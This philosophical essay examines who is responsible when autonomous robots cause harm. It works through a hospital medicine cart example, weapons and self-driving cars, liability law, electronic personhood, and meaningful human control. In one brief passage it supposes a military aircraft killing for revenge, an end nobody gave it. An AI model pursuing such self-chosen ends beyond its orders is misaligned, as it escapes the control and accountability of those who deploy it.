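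Giving a task to a strongly autonomous agent doesn't always excuse the person who gave it. In the mechanic example, Smith set the objective of maintaining the car. Jones takes the blame because he was a competent adult who had agreed to do the work, so Smith could reasonably rely on him. But Smith would share the blame if he had known that Jones was drunk, or if he had hired Jones to cut the brakes on a rival's car. Köhler can accept this, since he says only that strong autonomy can deflect responsibility.

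A bigger problem with the dog example is that Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas most people who send out robots don't want the harm that results. Suppose Jackson sends his dog to fetch a newspaper, and it knocks over a cyclist on the way. He set the objective and the dog chose the route, but whether he is to blame depends on whether he knew, or should have known, that it runs at bicycles. Köhler has shown that people are not excused because the machine chose how to do the task, but they might still be excused if they could not have known it would do what it did.

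A learning robot differs from a dog in ways that bear on what people could have known. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know that they sometimes bite. They have had much less time to learn how robots go wrong, and a robot may do something no dog or porter would do, such as taking every lift. Jackson can also watch his dog and call it back, whereas nobody walks beside the hospital cart. Finally, a maker can copy a robot's bad habits to a thousand other robots overnight, which can't happen with a dog's.

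Other differences make it harder to excuse the people behind a robot. Unlike a dog owner, a robot's maker can run its software through a million simulated trips before selling the robot, record everything the robot does, and restore an earlier version of the software if something goes wrong. A maker that skips these precautions can hardly use the robot's unpredictability as an excuse.

Dogs also seem to have aims of their own, which complicates Köhler's example. If Jackson's dog leaves the sofa and runs into the road after a cat, it is no longer pursuing the objective he gave it. But if he had let it off the lead beside a busy road, he would still be to blame for an accident. So even when an agent picks its own objective, its owner isn't excused if the agent can't take responsibility and the owner failed to take care. It is less plausible that the hospital cart has an objective of its own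 than that the dog does, so the cart's owner has less of an excuse.

Some researchers doubt that we can keep treating robots as instruments. David Gunkel's *Mind the gap* argues that machine learning and social robots challenge this view of technology. Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, considers the ability to learn decisive in assigning responsibility to a robot, and expects people to blame robots more as robots become able to do more by themselves. But he also notes that a landmine arguably explodes because of its constructor's agenda, not its own. One could say the same of a robot that learns better ways to do what its constructor wants. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, criticizes the comparison with dogs that Sullins used to argue that robots could be moral agents.

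It can be unclear whether a machine has chosen a means or an end. If an officer orders an aircraft to help win a battle, choosing which soldiers to kill looks like a choice of means. On Köhler's view, an aircraft that killed surrendering soldiers because guarding them would be too great a burden would still be an instrument of that order. But Sparrow also suggests that his aircraft might be avenging robots the enemy had destroyed, a motive no existing weapon is known to have. Nobody gave the aircraft that end, so Köhler's reply wouldn't apply, and Simpson and Müller's point about arming children would be more useful.

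### One injury in 100,000 trips

Even a well-designed robot will sometimes hurt people. Simpson and Müller argue that whether anyone is to blame depends on how reliable the robot ought to be, which they call its tolerance level. They compare the robot to a bridge. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a posted limit of five tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood of a severity expected only once every 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have taken resources from better uses.

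Sometimes a single failure doesn't show whether a product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller imagine a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we still need to know how many other people took it, and how many of them hallucinated, to tell whether the drug meets this standard.

Suppose a hospital robot is allowed to injure one person per 100,000 trips. The hospital doesn't know the robot's true rate. The table shows two possible rates and the number of injuries we would expect from each over 600,000 trips.

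| True rate | Expected injuries | Injuries the standard allows | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 120,000 | 5 | 6 | Nobody, unless someone was careless in a particular case |
| One in 20,000 | 30 | 6 | Whoever let the robot fall short of the standard |

If a robot with an injury rate of one in 120,000 breaks a visitor's ankle, she has been harmed, but the injury alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. If a technician skipped a brake check that morning, he could still be to blame for her injury, and the robot's average safety wouldn't excuse him.

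At a rate of one in 20,000, the robot injures 30 people, 24 more than the standard allows. The maker is at fault if it built the robot badly or exaggerated its safety. The hospital is at fault if it used the robot in conditions the maker had ruled out, such as on steep ramps. A public authority is at fault if it approved the robot without proper tests. We may never know which 24 people would have escaped injury if the robot had met the standard, but this doesn't excuse whoever made it so dangerous.

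The maker might plead that it didn't know the true injury rate, so it matters how thoroughly it tested the robot. If injuries happen independently, a robot with a rate of one in 20,000 trips has a 37 percent chance of completing 20,000 trips without hurting anyone. A clean trial of that length would therefore be poor evidence that the robot met a standard of one injury in 100,000 trips. To be 95 percent confident that it did, the maker would need about 300,000 trips without an injury, which would take one robot more than eight years at 100 trips a day. The dangerous robot would almost certainly fail such a trial, but a robot that just met the standard would usually fail too, so a fairer trial would be longer and allow some injuries. A maker who relied on 20,000 trips to promise the safer rate could not blame the injuries on bad luck.

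This approach also explains what is wrong with Matthias's demand for a guarantee. We don't require bridges or medicines never to fail, and we don't necessarily blame someone when they do. But the approach depends on setting the right standard. Simpson and Müller hold that robots in war must put civilians at less risk than human armies would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows. By analogy, if porters pushing trolleys injured only one person per 200,000 trips, a robot that injured one per 100,000 would make visitors less safe. If a standard allowed the robot's higher rate, the people who set it would be to blame, even if the maker met it.

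Reducing total harm isn't always enough either. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which 40 people would normally die from some risk. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but by making a million people much less safe than before. They object to the second policy because it sacrifices some people's safety for others' benefit. The same objection would apply to a hospital robot that reduced injuries overall but hit more blind visitors.

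Simpson and Müller conclude that there can be a "blameworthiness gap" for failures that a justified standard permits. Such a gap depends on how much risk people decided in advance to accept, and they can be asked to defend that decision.

### Answering without being at fault

The people involved may owe something to the injured visitor even if none of them did anything wrong. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He focuses on answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she fulfilled that obligation.

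Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that this was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgment of his part in the child's death. If a self-driving lorry killed the child, Kiener would look for answers from people such as the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it and the person using it.

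This is a good account of what people should do after an accident, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Kiener accepts that a driver can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care. So several people can have to answer for a harm that nobody is to blame for. This is still the kind of responsibility gap that worries Sparrow.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This would give victims somebody to turn to, and it might make a general more careful about which robots she approved. But it's hard to see how she could become blameworthy just by agreeing to it. If she had checked everything properly and the robot still bombed the wrong people, she might have to resign or apologize, but she would not be guilty of a war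 crime.

The legal scholar John Danaher worries about what he calls a retribution gap. After a serious harm, people want to punish someone, but if a robot caused the harm, there may be no suitable person to punish. He warns that people might then look for a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. These risks are a reason to take such cases seriously, but the public's desire to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment.

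Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, and each could arise with the hospital cart. There is a culpability gap if nobody can rightly be blamed for the late antibiotic. There is a moral accountability gap if the pharmacist can't explain to the patient why the software put her ward last. There is a public accountability gap if a public hospital can't explain its use of the cart to the citizens who pay for it. There is an active responsibility gap if the people who should prevent late deliveries don't know this is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it. Finding a culprit might close only the culpability gap. Software that explained its routes would help with accountability, but the porter might still not know he was supposed to watch for urgent drawers.

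### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers don't think technology has created a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that we have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that these are flexible enough to deal with new technology. This is plausible if responsibility includes explaining what happened and putting it right. It is less convincing as a reply to Matthias, who asked whether there is always someone we can justly hold responsible.

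Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that we have to see them as a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. He is right that the word "gap" suggests that something is missing, but a definition can't settle whether the missing thing is valuable. A harm may seem to call for blame until we learn that everyone took proper care, and then the absence of a culprit is good news about the people involved. Lauwaert and Oimann also hold that autonomous systems don't always produce a gap and that a gap isn't always a problem.

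Suppose that in 600,000 trips, porters would injure twelve people, all through carelessness, and a robot would injure five through nobody's fault. It would be strange to prefer the porters just because someone could be blamed for each injury. Sparrow might say that war is different, because an enemy's family is entitled to know who decided to kill him and why. That argument seems strong when somebody kills a person deliberately. It is weaker when a well-tested robot kills him by accident, especially if a human soldier would have been more likely to kill him.

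Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers both how philosophers have used the term "responsibility gap" and how we ought to define it. The definition matters because investigators can fail to find a culprit for different reasons. If the hospital has lost the records showing who turned off the urgent setting, somebody may be to blame without our knowing who, whereas if complete records show that everybody took proper care, there may be nobody to blame.

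An article on AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum" in which no single person controls the whole chain of events, machines act too fast for people to stop them, and legal rules assume that humans make decisions one after another. These problems are likely to make it hard to identify the responsible people and hold them to account, but they don't show that no one is responsible. If a company releases a system that acts too fast for anyone to supervise, it can still be asked to justify that decision.

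### Excuses for the late antibiotic

None of the people who let the hospital cart choose its route can excuse themselves just by saying that the cart chose it. Whether they have another excuse depends mostly on what they knew.

The pharmacist has a good excuse if she was taught that the cart delivered urgent drawers first, since she could reasonably trust her training. Her excuse is much weaker if the screen listed the stops before she pressed the button and she didn't look.

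The pharmacy manager, who left the urgent setting off, would need to show that he had good reason to think the delays would be harmless, for example because nurses always collected urgent medicines themselves.

The maker can point out that it supplied an urgent setting, which is a reasonable defense if it clearly told the hospital what the cart would do with the setting off, but a poor one if it hid the warning deep in the manual. The maker can't blame the delay on the cart having learned something unexpected, because the delay followed from the maker's rule about travel time.

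## Dividing responsibility among makers, owners and operators

Several people may lack a full excuse for the same harm. It's easiest to divide responsibility among them by starting with decisions, since people often make several decisions each and often make them jointly. Most of what a robot does depends on people's decisions about its aim, design, testing, release for sale, deployment in a particular place, supervision and maintenance. For each decision, an investigator can ask who controlled it, what they could have foreseen and what their roles required.

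Suppose an inquiry into the late antibiotic confirms that the pharmacist was taught that the cart goes to urgent wards first. The maker clearly explained in the manual that it does this only when the urgent setting is on. The manager read this, left the setting off and didn't tell the pharmacists. The porter's screen showed where the cart was but not what it carried. Nurses had complained twice that month about late urgent medicines, and the technician who looks after the cart filed the complaints without telling anyone.

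| Decision | Who had control | What they could foresee | What their role required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The manager, who preferred short rounds | Some urgent doses would be late | Getting medicines to patients in time |
| Design | The maker's engineers | Some hospitals would leave the setting off | Making the setting easy to find and understand |
| Testing | The maker's test team | Delays to urgent drawers, if they timed them | Timing urgent drawers as well as whole rounds |
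| Release | The maker's directors | Any delays that turned up in testing | Warning buyers |
| Deployment | The manager, and the pharmacist that evening | He knew the setting was off, but she didn't | Explaining the cart to staff (manager), loading it as taught (pharmacist) |
| Supervision | The porter | Nothing about the dose | Halting the cart if he saw a problem |
| Maintenance | The technician | More delays, after two complaints | Passing complaints on |

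The manager is most to blame, because he had control, knew the risk and had a duty to deal with it. The technician deserves some blame too, since he could have prevented the delay by forwarding an email. The pharmacist and the porter have good excuses. The maker seems to have done its job.

Blaming the technician doesn't make the manager any less to blame. If two people push a man off a bridge together, each is fully guilty of killing him. Compensation is different, because the patient has lost a definite amount of money and the shares people pay must add up to that amount. Someone who treats blame the same way may wrongly think that finding another culprit reduces his own share.

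### When everyone's share is small

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences. Writing one part of a robot's software has indirect and poorly defined consequences, which makes it difficult to assign responsibility for them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, identifies this problem in a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, where responsibility was dispersed across software engineers, safety operators and state regulators.

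Sometimes each person has done something slightly wrong and pleads that it made little difference. Suppose the cart leaves an urgent drawer until too late in its route 800 times a year, and four members of staff can each check for this mistake, independently catching and correcting it half the time. If all four check, one mistake in sixteen gets past them, so 50 doses arrive late. If one stops checking, 100 arrive late. He can truthfully say that three colleagues were still checking, but his lapse has made 50 more patients wait. If all four stop, all 800 doses arrive late. Each can say that his own check would have missed half of them, but it would have caught the other 400.

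The problem is harder when everybody has done their own job properly. The maker might reasonably expect hospitals to choose their own settings, while the hospital reasonably expects the factory settings to be safe, so nobody checks whether these expectations match. In an article on lethal autonomous weapons, Miller (2025) suggests redesigning people's roles to close such gaps. An institution can attach a new duty to a job, and whoever takes the job then has a moral responsibility that nobody had before. The hospital could make one pharmacist on each shift responsible for every urgent drawer until it reaches the ward. This would help with future deliveries, but it wouldn't make the pharmacist responsible for one that had already gone wrong, though a manager might be to blame for not creating the job sooner.

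Some people don't object to spreading responsibility out. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of their countries' wars. Following Simpson and Müller, it expects responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistakes to fall sometimes on the operator and sometimes on a defense contractor. Relieving a young soldier of that burden is a benefit if the contractor then takes it on. If everyone involved blames someone else, as in the example of the four checks, more people may die and nobody will feel responsible.

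### Nyholm's supervised partners

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Google promised to improve its software, and Tesla promised to improve its sensors.

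Nyholm accepts that such cars are limited agents, since they pursue goals, follow traffic rules and operate under the authority of people who can stop or change them. But they can't discuss the reasons for what they do or respond to criticism, so he doesn't regard them as responsible agents. He compares them to a small child raking leaves because a parent told her to. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the job and supervises it. Nyholm calls this a collaboration, unlike when a child decides for herself to play with her toys while a parent watches. If an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible for the robbery even if the child does most of it.

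On this view, Google and Tesla could both have been right. Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the person in the car responsible when that person supervises it and would take over if necessary. The company's engineers are the main people responsible when the company monitors its cars and keeps updating them to drive as it thinks they should. He draws the same contrast between officers who set a military robot's goals and the designers who keep adjusting it to suit those officers.

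Many cars now fit both descriptions, because the owner chooses the destination while the company decides how the car drives and updates its software. Nyholm leaves such cases open but suggests asking who is supervising the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. He would also consider who owns it and what each person's role is.

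These questions help investigators find everyone who might be responsible, but can also lead them to blame the wrong person. The porter is supervising the hospital cart, can stop it and is well placed to see where it goes. Three of Nyholm's questions therefore point to him, although he couldn't have known that the cart was carrying an urgent dose. Blaming supervisors for failures they had no real chance to prevent is a common mistake, so investigators also have to ask what each person could have foreseen.

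Nyholm uses "supervision" broadly, counting officers as supervising a robot if they would stop using it when it performs badly. This gives them control over whether the robot is used on later missions, but they may have no control over it during the current one. He limits his account to machines that people can control, update or at least stop, and he accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of advanced robots.

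### Weapons that carry out a programmer's decision

Nyholm treats a robot as a junior partner, while Alex Leveringhaus gives it a smaller role. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons are best understood as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. He had earlier compared the weapons to soldiers in *Much Ado About Killer Robots* (2013), on the grounds that the whole point of having a military is that soldiers don't choose their own targets.

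Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes two kinds of choice to answer the objection that the machine does choose, since its programmer doesn't know whom it will kill. A man called Tam makes a "macro-choice" when he programs a weapon to find and attack enemy soldiers, and the weapon's attack on one soldier and not another is a "micro-choice". Somebody who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't know which soldiers will die either, but we don't say that the shell decided to kill them.

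Unlike a mortar shell, though, an autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for a warship. Whoever deploys such a weapon knowingly imposes a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire, and for Leveringhaus the blame depends on whether that risk was reasonable. He thinks using an unpredictable weapon might be acceptable somewhere extremely remote but would be reckless in many of the places where states have recently fought.

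The comparison with soldiers also has a limit, which Leveringhaus himself points out. A soldier can refuse to shoot, out of pity or because the order is wrong, whereas a weapon that has picked a target will carry out its program. This seems to increase the responsibility of whoever sends the weapon, because an officer can't share the blame for a bad order with a robot as they could with a soldier who obeyed it.

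The word "programmer" can mislead when we apply this view to other machines, because Leveringhaus means the person who gives the weapon its mission, not the engineer who wrote its software years earlier. The pharmacist gave the cart its mission by entering the wards into it, but she had been told that it would put urgent drawers first. It was the manager who knowingly imposed the risk.

Leveringhaus looks to the state when individuals can't be held responsible. He mentions Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians in a shooting rampage. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. This shows that a state can pay for a wrong it didn't order without that making anyone in the government guilty of murder.

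### Miller on acting together

Neither Nyholm nor Leveringhaus says much about how several people can be responsible for one outcome. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, starts with the case of two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Each lifts his end on purpose to get the piano onto the truck, believing that the other is lifting too, and both know this about each other. Their aims depend on each other, since neither would try to move the piano alone. Two soldiers who happen to shoot at the same drone, which either could have destroyed alone, have the same aim but aren't acting jointly.

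Two robots could also lift the piano. Miller calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action, because the robots' programmers gave them the task and they have no beliefs or intentions of the relevant kind. He concludes that only a robot's operators, designers and owners can be held accountable for what it does.

His article on autonomous weapons applies the idea to a drone crew. A soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study the drone's video and correctly conclude that he is burying one, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing. Military rules might still make the commander alone answerable for it within the institution. Miller adds that politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable autonomous weapon when they know or should know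 the danger are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

This account works well for a drone crew, whose members all know what they are doing together, but it is harder to extend to a manufacturer. The cart's engineers wanted to build something that would sell, and they may not have known that this hospital existed. Miller could reply that large enterprises consist of layers of joint action, as when separate teams in a computer security department detect an attack, respond to it and repair the damage. But those teams have the same employer and purpose, and only a contract connects the maker to the hospital. It seems simpler to hold the engineers responsible for how they designed the cart, whether or not they were acting jointly with the pharmacist.

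Joint responsibility also doesn't determine how much blame each person deserves. Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, so he could hold the pharmacist jointly responsible for the delivery without blaming her.

### Groups that include a robot

Another possibility is to hold the whole group responsible, including the robot. The hospital's staff and its cart delivered the medicine together, so perhaps they are jointly to blame for the delay. Some philosophers think robots could bear part of the responsibility in such a group even if they couldn't bear all of it alone.

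In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, arguing that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partially responsible either. This seems right. A hammer doesn't bear one percent of the responsibility for a murder, however much it contributed to the victim's death. A robot does far more by itself than a hammer, but this greater task autonomy doesn't make it a moral agent.

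Hakli and Mäkelä had previously compared robots with groups of people in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that ultimate responsibility for what a committee does stays with its members, because the members set it up for their own purposes and it can act only through them. They think this is true even when the committee reaches a conclusion that none of its members holds, and so may seem to have a mind of its own. They admit that the argument doesn't fully apply to robots, since a robot, unlike a committee, can at some point act without continuous human control. Their case against responsible robots therefore depends on how engineers gave the robot its values. *Designing responsible agents* disputes that part, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories. Even if that is correct, it doesn't make the cart responsible, because the cart can't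 act on moral reasons.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* raises a related worry that, if current AI systems can't grasp moral matters, we can't assume a group that is partly AI is open to blame as governments and other organizations are. The worry grows as machines take over more of the group's decisions. A hospital that uses a robot cart still has managers who can recognize a moral objection, but one run almost entirely by software might not.

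*Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* argues that people's actions and an algorithm's are sometimes so closely intertwined that we can no longer attribute accountability to individuals and need a form of collective accountability instead. Such cases may well exist, and it would be reasonable to make an organization answer for them. But the organization can do that through its directors, who decided to let people and software become so entangled, without the software being held accountable too.

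### Where the accounts disagree about the cart

Under all four accounts, the cart itself isn't morally responsible. Given the inquiry's findings, the manager would probably be responsible under all four. The accounts would differ if the maker reviewed every hospital's trips each month and adjusted the software, and its engineers had noticed urgent drawers arriving late.

Nyholm's account would now make the engineers central, because they monitor the cart and adjust it to drive as they think it should. Leveringhaus's account would still point first to the manager, who put the cart to work knowing the risk. Miller could hold the engineers and the manager jointly responsible, because both had the relevant information. Hakli and Mäkelä's arguments imply that neither the cart nor any group that includes it can be responsible, but they don't establish which of the people involved is most responsible.

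Miller's verdict seems best here, although it doesn't depend on his theory of joint action. The engineers controlled the software, knew about the delays and had taken on the job of reviewing trips. The manager could have turned on the urgent setting at any time. Each had enough control and knowledge to prevent the delay, so neither can use the other as an excuse.

### How the law decides who pays

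A patient can receive compensation even if nobody settles these disagreements, because legislatures can decide in advance who is liable. This response to machines is an old one. Totaro (2023) notes in *Machine or Robot?* that legal systems introduced strict liability, which doesn't require fault, as automated machines spread in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They did so because an accident might not result from any human act.

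Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A court can apply this definition of task autonomy without considering whether the car has aims of its own. Each authorized car must have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that takes responsibility for how it drives itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. She still has other duties, such as keeping it insured, and must take over when the car properly signals her to. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever is liable for the accident. The whole scheme under the 2024 Act cannot operate until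 detailed regulations are in place, and in June 2025 the government said it was aiming to have it running in the second half of 2027.

California has dealt with the narrower problem of traffic tickets, which police normally give to the driver. A driverless car has no driver, so a state law passed in 2024 allows officers, from July 1, 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The notice isn't a fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether the company may keep its permit.

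The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult for her.

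The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the rules that go back to 1985. If a hospital in the EU bought its cart in 2025, the patient would have to rely on those older rules or on a claim against the hospital. If the cart was sold in 2027, she could use the new rules but would still need to show that it was defective, and a clear manual and a working urgent setting would weaken her case. The directive wouldn't make the manufacturer pay just because the manager had chosen badly.

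In each of these laws, legislators assigned liability to a person or company that can pay compensation or change the machine. That is a sensible way to decide who should compensate victims, but liability is poor evidence of blame, since the technician who ignored two complaints may never pay anything.

### Making the robot a legal person

In February 2017, the European Parliament made a more radical suggestion. It asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" in the long run, so that the robots themselves would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The same resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and implement them "independently of external control or influence". It added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature", so it was not claiming that robots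 govern themselves as people do. Totaro finds even this technical definition uncertain, because it leaves open when a machine "takes decisions" and where human control ends.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot couldn't have the legal status of a human being, because it would then have human rights, or the legal status of a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it. Miller likewise argues that a company's actions, unlike a robot's, consist partly of what people do.

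These objections are convincing if legal personality is supposed to recognize something about the robot. Legislators could instead use it purely as an accounting device, giving each robot its own fund and insurance. But because the cart has no money, the maker or the hospital would have to supply the fund, and it would be simpler to make them liable or require them to insure the cart. If the fund ran out, the patient might get nothing while the people who profited from the cart kept their own money.

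The Commission never proposed a law to create electronic persons. In October 2020, the Parliament itself said it wasn't necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

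## Choosing which decisions to keep for human judgment

Blame and compensation come after a harm, but the last of the six questions, which decision should have stayed with a person, is more useful beforehand, while a hospital or an army is still choosing what to delegate. Human judgment means a person weighing the reasons for and against an act in the particular case. Nobody can weigh every case, and a robot cart would be useless if a pharmacist had to approve each turn in the corridor. Anyone who wants to keep a decision for people therefore needs a reason, and the choice of reason matters because better machines would remove some but not others.

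### Accuracy, answerability and dignity

The most obvious reason to keep a decision for humans is that they would make it more accurately than a machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes that in war this will eventually stop being true. He points out that robots feel no fear or anger and that their makers can program them to be more cautious than soldiers about opening fire, as Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Arkin admitted that engineers would first have to overcome "daunting problems", such as telling targets apart well enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that current and foreseeable weapons still fall short of well-trained, conscientious soldiers in many situations. But if engineers solved those problems, accuracy would become a reason to delegate. Similarly, a hospital would need a good reason to ignore software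 that made fewer dosing errors than its doctors.

Another reason to keep a decision for human judgment is that somebody must be able to answer for the result. Better performance makes harm rarer, but anyone who is harmed still needs to know whom to ask for an explanation. The person who answers doesn't always have to have made the particular decision, since a manager can answer for a policy. If a patient's vitamins come late, the manager can reasonably say that the software is on time in 99 percent of cases. A statistic like that would be a poor answer for parents whose child a court has taken away, because they want to know why the court reached that decision in their case.

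The parents may also have a claim to a human decision on grounds of dignity. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, applied this argument to war, arguing that letting machines decide to kill people is an affront to human dignity. Better performance can't remove this objection, because the objection is to a machine making the decision at all.

It's less clear what a human decision gives the person affected. A defendant may want a judge because a judge can listen to things that aren't covered on any form, and because she has to face the person she is sending to prison. Listening matters partly because it helps her choose the right sentence, and a machine might one day do it too, but having to face the defendant is a different kind of reason and seems closer to what Heyns had in mind.

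The argument that letting robots decide to kill violates the victims' dignity is strongest when a human attacker would have had a real chance to see the victim as a person, for example when a soldier at close range is trying to surrender. Soldiers rarely consider the people they kill as individuals. An artillery crew kills people it never sees, and most people who accept war accept that. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim individually, the argument condemns much of ordinary warfare along with robots. If dignity requires only that a person decide to attack enemy soldiers in a certain place, an officer who launches a robot has met that requirement.

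Respecting dignity could also lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians while taking a town, and robots would wrongly kill four. Anyone who insisted on soldiers for the sake of dignity would be accepting six more deaths, and the civilians in the town would probably prefer the robots. It therefore seems that a large enough difference in accuracy can outweigh concern for dignity.

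To use these reasons in advance, a planner can break a task into decisions and check each one.

| Decision | Would a machine decide worse today? | Must someone answer for this particular choice? | Does the person affected have a claim to a human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which corridor the cart takes | No | No, answering for the policy is enough | No |
| Which of two urgent patients gets a drug first | Yes, if it knows nothing about their condition | Yes | Perhaps |
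| Whether to stop treating a dying patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to shoot down a rocket heading for a town | No, people are often too slow | No, if someone answers for installing the system | No, the target is a rocket |
| Whether to shoot a particular person | Often | Yes | Yes, if the dignity argument is right |

Better machines would change only the answers to questions about accuracy. If the hospital's software learned to predict how much a delay would harm each patient, it might rank urgent drugs better than a tired pharmacist. The hospital would still have to decide whether a family asking why their father came second would accept an explanation of how the software works.

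For some decisions, nobody could ever collect the evidence that a machine decides well. Launching nuclear weapons is one example, because a government can't carry out repeated launches and count the mistakes, as a hospital can by recording a thousand of the cart's trips.

### Tracking and tracing

Keeping a decision for people is pointless if they don't really control it. People have "meaningful human control" over a machine when its conduct can be traced to their reasons and decisions. The campaign group Article 36 put the phrase at the center of the debate on weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it caught on partly because of its "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments use the same words while disagreeing about the details.

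Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that those people would have good reason to want something different, the system should behave differently.
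- **Tracing.** What the system does must trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

They adapted these conditions from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, but they require the machine to respond to reasons and a person to accept responsibility.

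The hospital cart failed the tracking condition on the night of the late antibiotic. The hospital's reason for sending out medicine was to treat patients in time, but the cart responded only to travel time. The cart passed the tracing condition, because the manager understood what it would do with the urgent setting off. A porter walking beside it with his hand on the stop button would have made it track the hospital's reasons better only if he knew what was in the drawers.

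So a machine can be under meaningful human control without anyone operating it, and having an operator does not guarantee that control. This is the account's main advantage over requiring a "human in the loop", which specifies where the person is but not what she can achieve. The account's weakness is that it gives no procedure for deciding whether a machine is under such control, so two governments could argue for years about whether a missile responds to the relevant moral reasons.

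### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose something closer to a procedure. They reject rules that demand the same kind of control over every weapon. One such rule would let a weapon choose its own targets within limits that people set beforehand on target type, time and area. This works reasonably well when commanders know where the targets are, but can fail when civilians move into the area after launch.

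In their model, the control required depends on the weapon and how people use it, but people must always keep three roles. They must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't turn into an attack on civilians. They must attract accountability, so that somebody can be held legally responsible if the weapon's use violates the law. They must exercise moral agency, so that a machine that can't make moral judgments doesn't decide whether people live or die. These roles roughly match the reasons of accuracy, answerability and dignity.

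The levels of control that such a model has to choose among are easier to see in a list by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person considers a target and starts the attack.
2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
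5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control as the default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less control only through an international agreement on a specific weapon and its use, after finding that people would still fill the three roles.

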